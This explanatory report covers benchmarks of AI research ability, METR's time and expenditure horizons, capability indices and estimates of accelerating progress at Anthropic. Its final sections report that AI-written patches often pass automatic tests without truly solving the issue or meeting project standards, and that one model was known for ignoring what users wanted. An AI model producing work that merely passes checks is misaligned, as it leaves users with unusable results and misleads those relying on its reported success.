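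CORE-Bench tests an easier kind of replication, in which the agent gets the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. An agent that can rerun existing code may still be unable to write it from a paper's description, so saturating CORE-Bench is little evidence of how well agents do on PaperBench. Newer tests such as *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several scientific disciplines, will add further measures.

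PaperBench also had people attempt replications, and how well the agents did compared with them depended on how much time was allowed. METR found the same on its own research benchmark.

### Why the human and AI curves cross

RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, consists of open-ended research-engineering problems, some of which later became part of METR's time-horizon suite. Each solution gets a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, which can be plotted against the time or money spent. According to METR (2026), agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones in both RE-Bench and PaperBench.

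METR explains this with a model of apple picking. An agent picks fast but reaches only the low branches, while a person picks slowly but can also reach higher ones. The agent leads at first and then runs out of apples. A second run of the same agent doesn't double the harvest, because the low branches are already bare. The model assumes that some kinds of improvement are out of the agent's reach however much it spends. If so, how agents compare with people on a problem should depend on how much work other agents have done on it, but not on how much people have done.

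METR (2026) draws this as two curves of score against spending, with the agent's curve flattening sooner. A small calculation shows what happens to their crossing point as agents improve. Suppose that a person makes one unit of progress per $1,000, and that an agent that spends x thousand dollars makes

a(x) = 2 × x^γ

units. The exponent γ says how well the agent uses extra money. If it is 1, doubling the budget doubles the progress, and lower values mean that returns diminish. The curves cross where 2 × x^γ = x, so the crossing is at x = 2^(1/(1−γ)).

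| γ | Budget at which the person catches up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,000 |
| 0.6 | $5,700 |
| 0.7 | $10,100 |
| 0.8 | $32,000 |
| 0.9 | $1,024,000 |
| 1.0 | Never |

With equal steps in γ, the crossing budget grows faster than any exponential, and after the last step there is no crossing. Fairly steady improvement in the agent could therefore produce explosive growth in the crossing budget. METR expects the crossing to disappear at some point. It notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, AI research would count as automated under many definitions.

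In most of its runs on four RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the average score that people reach after about a day's work, which is the threshold METR uses for its time horizon. People with a week or a month might still do better than the agent. RE-Bench and PaperBench have curves of score against working time for both people and agents, but METR says that most benchmarks of this kind have either no human score or only one, measured at 8 or 40 hours of work. That isn't enough to show where the curves cross.

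### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. The score is the old running time divided by the new one. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

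The table shows what these scores mean for a program that takes 100 minutes at the start.

| | Speed-up | New running time | Time saved | Halvings of the running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3x | 33 minutes | 67 minutes | 1.6 |
| Skilled researcher | 4x | 25 minutes | 75 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52x | 1.9 minutes | 98 minutes | 5.7 |

From the first model to the last, the speed-up grew 17-fold, the time saved grew by less than half, and the number of halvings in running time grew 3.6-fold. All three measures correctly describe the same three programs. The speed-up factor is the right measure of how many more experiments fit into a day. Halvings are arguably better for comparing skill, because separate improvements multiply. Two changes that each halve the running time give a 4x speed-up, and a third raises it to 8x, even though the third may have been no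 harder to find.

A speed-up has no fixed maximum, but if a share q of the original running time is unavoidable, no rewrite can achieve more than 1/q. A 52x result therefore means that at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable. If the starting code had already been four times faster, the same final program would have scored 13x, and the researcher's 4x would have been 1x, or no gain. Anthropic acknowledges that the factor depends heavily on the starting code and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. It considers the comparison between models more informative, which is reasonable because the models all start from the same code.

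Anthropic concludes that Claude has become "superhuman" at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment. But the human figure covers at most one working day, and Anthropic doesn't say how much computing the models used or how far a researcher would get in a month. Anthropic also runs the test on its own models and reports the results. A developer that uses the same test at every release may train models that are especially good at it, even without intending to.

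Going from 3x to 52x in eleven months is 4.1 doublings, or one every 2.7 months. But two points can't show whether the growth was exponential. Halfway between the two dates, exponential growth would give a speed-up of about 12x and linear growth about 27x. Anthropic runs the test at every release and could settle this with the scores of the models in between.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the cost of experiments, which can be a large part of the cost of AI research.

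METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model has to predict unseen text to a fixed standard. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. In an earlier note, METR (2026) favored such contests because the task resembles real AI research, the long list of records gives a rough idea of the human effort involved, and agents can compete under comparable conditions.

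To estimate how much human labour an improvement takes, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They had spent 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model had underestimated the hours for the six known records. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds up to $2,500.

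This price is very uncertain. For one record, a contributor reported 40 hours, while the model's estimate was about 7. METR's 95% interval for the correction alone gives a price between roughly $1,600 and $3,900. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took.

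METR then had six AI models try to speed up the code of record 78, from March 2026, which trained the language model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, because their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR timed their final programs again. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 cut the training time by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. People would have needed about $3,750 to achieve the larger gain.

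Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks that a better harness would waste less on them. It doesn't expect this to change the horizons much, because the agents' curves soon become almost flat. The effect shows up when METR varies the price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
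| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the price gives the agent's gain at that point. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.92% after spending $2,300 and 0.94% after spending $9,400, so the last $7,100 added only 0.02 percentage points.

An error in the human price would distort the growth rate of the horizons in the table as well as their level. METR's time horizon doesn't have this weakness, because a uniform error in the human times leaves its doubling time unchanged. In the table, a tenfold change in the human price shifts one model's horizon 59-fold and the other's 120-fold, and at the lowest price their order reverses. METR regards the size of the gain as more stable than the horizon, and the figures for the two higher prices support this.

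Some of the gains had little practical use. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas acceptable. Those ideas account for roughly 60% of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. He would reject changes that only worked for this exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish. He liked GPT-5.5's new method of loading data, but called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs".

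### Starting from code that is already fast

The goal of both Anthropic's task and the NanoGPT speedrun is to train a small model faster. Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52x speed-up on the first, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.015x on the second. The models, the code and probably the budgets differ, but the main reason for the gap is surely that contributors had already made the speedrun code more than 30 times faster before METR's agents began.

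The same thing happened to people. In the first 18 records, a 1% gain cost about $200 of labour, mostly because contributors were bringing in techniques that others had already worked out. After that, the cost rose to about $2,500. A test that starts from untuned code measures the cheap early gains. AI companies have worked on their own training code for years, so the later gains are more relevant to them. METR thinks it plausible that agents do well on textbook problems but can't improve highly optimized algorithms.

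A very advanced starting point can also make agents look worse than they are. An AI system had already set record 72, so some of the gains that agents find easily were gone. A gain of 1 to 1.5% is also what a person typically contributes in one or two records. It is still small relative to the whole contest, which METR estimates took roughly $250,000 of human labour.

METR couldn't simply choose an older starting point, because models might recall techniques from later records. When it ran agents from record 12, set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records. METR left those runs out of its results. The models it tested on record 78 showed no knowledge of later records.

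The expenditure horizons also cover only agents that work alone, and they will soon be out of date. The news site The Decoder notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which all came out after the models in the study.

### Which series could support a growth law

To estimate a doubling time, an analyst needs results for several models from different dates on the same tasks, with the same harness and budget, and a score that can keep doubling.

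| Test | What the score measures | Room to grow | Results over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Share of attempts that earn a medal | Up to 100% | 26 entries with different harnesses, models and running times |
| PaperBench | Weighted share of criteria met | Up to 100% | Variants that grade different parts of the work |
| RE-Bench | Score at a given budget | Depends on the task | Curves for people and agents, not summarized by their crossing point |
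| Anthropic's speed-up task | Old running time divided by new | An unknown limit | Two models, eleven months apart |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Budget at which people catch up | Unlimited until the curves stop crossing | Six models in one study, two of them at $0 |

None of these series is good enough to establish exponential growth. MLE-bench has by far the most results, and the share of competitions in which complete systems win medals has risen from about a sixth to well over half. The results don't show how much of that rise came from the models. Using only R&D-Agent's entries would leave three points, one of them from a shorter run. The expenditure horizons rise from $0 to $3,300, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero.

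Anthropic's task comes closest to the right design because every model gets the same code and the score can double several times before it nears a limit. The two published scores show that Claude became much better at it in less than a year. Scores for every release, along with the number of runs and the computing power used for each, would show whether the growth was exponential.

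## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Medals on MLE-bench can't be converted into speed-ups or dollars, so those series can't show which skill is growing fastest. Percentage scores are also hard to compare, because the ranking can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose that in one year the best score on test A rises from 50% to 70%, and the best score on test B rises from 90% to 96%. Test A gained more than three times as many percentage points, but test B gained slightly more in log-odds (0.98 versus 0.85).

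Log-odds correct for the way percentage scores flatten near 0% and 100%, but they don't make comparisons between benchmarks fair. For the same improvement in ability, log-odds rise faster on a benchmark whose tasks are close in difficulty. That alone could explain why SWE-bench Pro's log-odds rose almost three times as fast as those of Humanity's Last Exam.

Analysts can put different benchmarks on one scale either by estimating an underlying ability for each model from all its scores or by expressing every test's results in a unit from outside AI, such as hours of human work.

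### A shared scale of ability

A capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study that Google DeepMind funded. They assume that a model's score p on a benchmark follows

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

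or, in log-odds,

ln(p/(1−p)) = a(C − D)

Here C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope a is larger when the benchmark's tasks are closer in difficulty. Exam designers use similar formulas for single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply theirs to whole benchmarks because many developers publish only overall scores.

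In the simplest case, every slope is 1. Suppose a model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one. Its log-odds are +2.2 and −2.2, so the tests are 4.4 apart in difficulty. If its successor scores 50% on the hard test, ability has risen by 2.2. The same gain raises the score on the easy test only from 90% to 98.8%. The table adds an older model that scored 50% on the easy test. Scores in brackets are predictions for tests the model was not run on.

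| | Easy test | Hard test | Ability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | (1.2%) | 0 |
| Middle model | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Successor | (98.8%) | 50% | 4.4 |

The older model and the successor have no test in common, but the middle model was evaluated on both tests, which links them. Such chains let an index cover many years, even though each benchmark is informative only briefly before it saturates.

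Unequal slopes change the result. If the easy test had a slope of 2, the middle model's score of 90% would place the model only 1.1 above that test's difficulty, and the two tests would be 3.3 apart instead of 4.4. Comparing the slopes requires scores from at least two models on both tests. If the second model's log-odds are higher than the first's by 2 on the easy test and by 1 on the hard test, the easy test's slope is twice as large.

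Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use consistent setups, and others from outside sources, where the harness often differs from model to model. They then used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best predicted the real scores.

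Many sets of numbers fit equally well. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if you halve them all and double every slope. To settle on one set, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1-mini at 2.16 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two. The public ECI uses a different scale, on which leading models score around 150. The zero point is arbitrary on both scales, so only differences are meaningful, and a rise from 150 to 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% better.

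### One number for many skills

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully describe a model, but their formula predicts scores fairly well. On average, it accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified's programming tasks than its overall ability predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score above their predictions, while several Claude models scored below theirs. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers per model explain most of the differences in benchmark scores. One is close to general ability. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude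 models.

The growth rate of an index therefore depends on which benchmarks it includes. If coding ability rises by 1 unit a year and the ability to interpret images by 0.2, an index made mostly of coding tests will rise several times as fast as one made mostly of image tests. The growth rate also depends on how benchmarks are divided, because splitting one test into two halves gives it about twice the weight even though the questions are the same.

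The hardest benchmarks are also the hardest to place on the scale. Most models score near zero on a new benchmark, and in that range a small difference in score implies a large difference in difficulty. With a slope of 1, a score of 2% instead of 4% raises the estimated difficulty by 0.7, while a score of 50% instead of 52% raises it by only 0.08. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

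METR has its own index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues modelled separately from the time horizon in METR's November 2026 update. That update covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research and development, a narrower subject than the ECI's mix of benchmarks. A one-point gain on the MCI therefore isn't interchangeable with a one-point gain on the ECI, even if both indices rank the models in the same order.

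### Hours of human work as a common unit

Time horizons allow benchmarks to be compared without an invented scale, because an hour of work means the same in programming as in mathematics. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks from published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people.

METR fitted its usual curve, which has a 50% horizon h and a steepness b, where scores were available for single tasks or for groups of easy and hard tasks. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score, which isn't enough to determine both h and b. For these, METR assumed that b was 0.6, roughly the average on its own suite, and searched for the h that would produce the published score.

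That assumption can have a large effect. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people eight minutes, and the best score rises from 30% to 70%.

| Assumed b | Horizon at 30% | Horizon at 70% | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 minutes | 57 minutes | 50-fold |
| 0.6 | 3.0 minutes | 21 minutes | 7-fold |
| 1.2 | 4.9 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.7-fold |

METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks for which it had detailed results. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the real b is much higher than 0.6, and the shortcut overestimated how fast the horizon grew.

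METR's main results, for models available in the first half of 2025, were as follows.

| Field | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Calculated by a different method | About 20 months |
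| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | |

A 40-fold to 100-fold difference is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was 21 to 27 months behind software, which agrees with METR's estimate of about two years. On these figures, computer use was behind software but not clearly improving more slowly, while self-driving was both behind and improving more slowly.

The evidence for computer use is fairly weak. METR had no breakdown by difficulty for OSWorld, a test of using desktop programs, so the growth rate it estimated depends on the value it assumed for b. The human times come from the lengths of recorded demonstrations, which METR increased by 38% because people succeeded on only 72% of the tasks. The OSWorld paper also traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better software for controlling the mouse could therefore raise the horizon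 suddenly, even if models improved little at planning long tasks.

Other estimates of how long humans take are even rougher. For Mock AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For another set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself solving them.

Human time also has to predict which tasks are difficult for models, and sometimes it doesn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. But answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily require more reasoning, and a person can skip through the video. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the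 models on it had a b below 0.25, which means that doubling the length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

As scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, approached the maximum, the best models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so METR could not measure these models' time horizons reliably.

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But this finding covers only benchmarks, which METR suspects people may tend to build in fields where progress is about to happen. METR also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

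### A straight line can be an exponential

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). Because the units of C have no natural meaning, the straight line doesn't settle whether AI progress is linear or whether METR's exponential is an artefact of measuring in hours.

Define a new ability E = e^C and a new difficulty F = e^D. The formula for the score then becomes

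p/(1−p) = (E/F)^a

This predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. If C rises by 0.55 a year, E grows by a factor of 1.73 a year and doubles every 15 months. The same progress is then linear when plotted as C and exponential when plotted as E, and no benchmark result could show that either description is wrong.

Hours are different because people can add them up, pay for them and compare them with a working day. If models go from one-hour to two-hour tasks in one year and to four-hour tasks in the next, task length has doubled twice, whatever formula an analyst uses. But doubling the length of a task doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount, as Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long.

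### Converting an index score into hours

Ho and colleagues connected the two scales by comparing their abilities with METR's horizons for the same models. They fitted a straight line between C and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and checked it on the rest. With h in minutes, the result was

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

A steady rise of 0.55 a year on the index means exponential growth in the horizon in hours, which multiplies by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. The horizon therefore doubles every 4.1 months, although Ho and colleagues give the doubling time as "around 5 months" in one place and about 4 in another.

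The next table applies the formula to five models and compares the results with METR's measurements on its 2025 suite.

| Model | Ability C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | about 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes |
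| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula does well here, but it was probably fitted to some of these models. On the models held back for checking, it accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The typical error in the logarithm is then √0.15, or 39%, of its typical spread. If horizons in the sample typically differ from the average by a factor of six, converted horizons are typically off by a factor of two.

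That is still better than most single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had enough data to try the same conversion with 18 of them, and the median R² was 0.62. For SWE-bench Verified, R² was negative, which means that predicting the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. The same models can evidently compare quite differently on two tests that both consist of programming tasks.

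Small errors in the index become large errors in the predicted horizon. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, which the formula converts to a twofold range of horizons. Forecasts can also be wrong because the line bends or has the wrong slope. Extending the index's trend to October 2028 gives an ability of about 4.4, far above GPT-5's 2.65. Over that distance, a 10% lower slope would cut the predicted horizon almost in half. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for that date, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

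There is some reason to expect a bend. If tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty, a small gain in ability would have been enough for models to go from completing 2-minute tasks to completing 30-minute ones. A line fitted to models from both below and above that range would then be too steep for longer tasks, so it would overestimate the converted horizons of newer models.

The converted hours also depend on which task suite the horizons came from, so a formula fitted to METR's newer suite would give different hours for the same index score. And the index can rise because models improve at mathematics, even if they make no progress on the software tasks METR times.

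A converted horizon is therefore a prediction of what METR would find, and weaker evidence than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026 and compares it with company data.

### The speed-up of 2024

Speed-ups are easier to compare across scales than growth rates, because multiplying a whole index by 20, for example, changes its growth rates but not their ratio. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the ability of frontier models, with the date of the bend estimated from the data as April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. For time horizons, the equivalent is the ratio of the doubling times. Kwa and colleagues noticed a possible drop in doubling time from seven months to four in 2024, which would be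 a speed-up of 1.75 times.

Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test how far such a bend can be trusted. When all the simulated models began to improve twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported a speed-up in 38% of the simulations that had none, and in more than half under the worst conditions. They had set a twofold increase as the threshold for reporting a speed-up, and the increase in the real data was just below that.

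Later work by Epoch AI strengthens the case that progress has sped up. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. It also found that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well each predicted data that was not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon.

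Epoch links the change to reasoning models. The bend in the ECI comes several months before the first of those models, but its fitted date is imprecise because each model's score is uncertain. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that range equals more than five months of progress.

The ECI and METR's horizons both show the effect, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to have produced all of it. Their estimates of its size still differ (90% against 40%), and a change in the mix of benchmarks could produce that kind of difference.

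### Anthropic's index since October 2025

The newest claim of a speed-up concerns only Anthropic. The company calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which can include unreleased models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

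According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Including them gives a more current picture of progress inside Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can test them.

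Other choices in the analysis change the result more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. When METR included models from all developers, it was 1.4. METR says this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

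The choice of index could also play a part. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd tries to explain why Anthropic's index (the AECI) and Epoch's differ. His best guess is that the AECI has more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's index. If so, the AECI gives more weight to work that Anthropic's models are known to be good at.

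METR judges overall that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR warns that the figure may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low if AI takes over more of the research, or if the AECI misses some of the models' growing effect on real work.

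As for the cause, METR is confident that computing power for training did not start to grow faster. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

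Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The factor of 1.9 is a credible estimate from an outside group with unusual access, but it deserves less confidence than a result that others can reproduce.

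METR's starting period begins in March 2024, almost exactly when Epoch's speed-up begins. Multiplying 1.9 by 1.9 to estimate that progress is now 3.6 times as fast as before 2024 would mix two indices and two sets of models.

Applying such a factor to horizons measured in hours is also risky. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of an earlier jump in Anthropic's results, put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at three to four months. By its calculation, horizons would double every one to two months if they sped up as much as the index. The horizons reported with METR's November update doubled about every 3.6 months. This gives no direct support for a doubling time of one to two months, but the update covers only public models, so it doesn't rule out a speed-up inside Anthropic.

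### How to compare two trend lines

A fair comparison of progress on two benchmarks takes six steps.

1. Choose models from the same period and the same developers, with similar harnesses and budgets. Date them all by the same event. If an analyst dates old models by their release but new ones by the end of training, three months earlier, a year will seem to contain fifteen months of progress.
2. Correct percentage scores for lucky guesses and faulty questions, and convert them to log-odds. Leave out scores close to the floor or the ceiling, where a few tasks can change the result.
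3. Put both series in one unit. For an index, divide each benchmark's growth in log-odds by its slope a, which requires several models that took both tests. For hours, check first that tasks that take people longer are also harder for the models.
4. Compare yearly gains in points on an index, and doubling times in hours. Don't compare percentage growth in an index with anything, because its zero point is arbitrary.
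5. To find out whether progress sped up on both, use the same dates for both series and compare the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one.
6. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable start dates, benchmarks and sets of models, and report the whole range. A difference between two trend lines that is smaller than this range may come from the analyst's choices.

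## What automatic grading leaves out

Capability indices and time horizons put benchmark results on a common scale, but programs graded most of the work behind those results. Automatic graders make it easy to give every new model the same tasks. But they check only part of what makes work good, so a model can pass with work that a colleague would send back. Benchmarks that rely on them must also leave out tasks that no program can grade. Both limits would remain even if every test had none of the faults that auditors found in SWE-bench.

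### Working code that isn't finished

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic grading with human review of the same work on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Fifteen issues came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three came from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. Human developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

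One issue was a request for a function that cuts a piece out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. This is hard because a computer may store a single family emoji as several codes, which the function has to keep together. The developers had written 26 tests for it, covering cases such as an empty text, emoji with different skin tones, and positions counted from the end.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a simple harness without seeing the developers' tests. It passed those tests in 38% of its runs (95% confidence interval: ±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches, at most one per issue, and judged whether the project could merge each one into its main code without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none was ready to merge. The table shows how many patches had each kind of problem.

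| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests were good at detecting whether the main function worked, but not at detecting the other problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average issue.

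Four passing patches are too few to show how often such work is unfinished. Even if half of all passing patches could be merged, a sample of four would contain only unusable ones one time in 16. METR's own staff reviewed the patches, and both projects have stricter standards than much commercial software. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the study, *METR Research Update*, wanted it repeated with another model because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted.

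### What maintainers would merge

METR's 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, which found the 24-point gap described in the first section, was larger and used four real maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. The automatic grader had passed 265 of those patches.

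The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would at work, without being told who or what had written each one. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR also told them to ignore missing tests. This favoured the models, because METR's staff had found that fault in every passing patch in 2025.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

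The grader's pass rate exceeded the maintainers' acceptance rate by an average of 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it. These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the attempts and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By this calculation, maintainers would reject a little over four in ten passing patches for reasons other than their own inconsistency. METR describes the share as roughly half.

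The 68% comes from 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be substantial at 16 points if the true rate were 55%, and it would be 30 points if the rate were 81%.

It also doesn't come from the grader rejecting good work, since the study counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected by the maintainers. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid solution.

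Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests were now faulted only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

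METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on the models' abilities, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a patch after the first review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the style problems. The study therefore measures how much a test score overstates the value of an unrevised attempt.

### Whether the gap grows with newer models

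The two sets of results differ in level, but it is much less clear whether they also differ in growth rate. METR converted both into 50% time horizons, using the estimates of human working time that come with SWE-bench Verified. Horizons let us compare growth by ratio, which percentage points do not. The last column is calculated from the rounded horizons.

| Model | Horizon by automatic grader | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Ratio |
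|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

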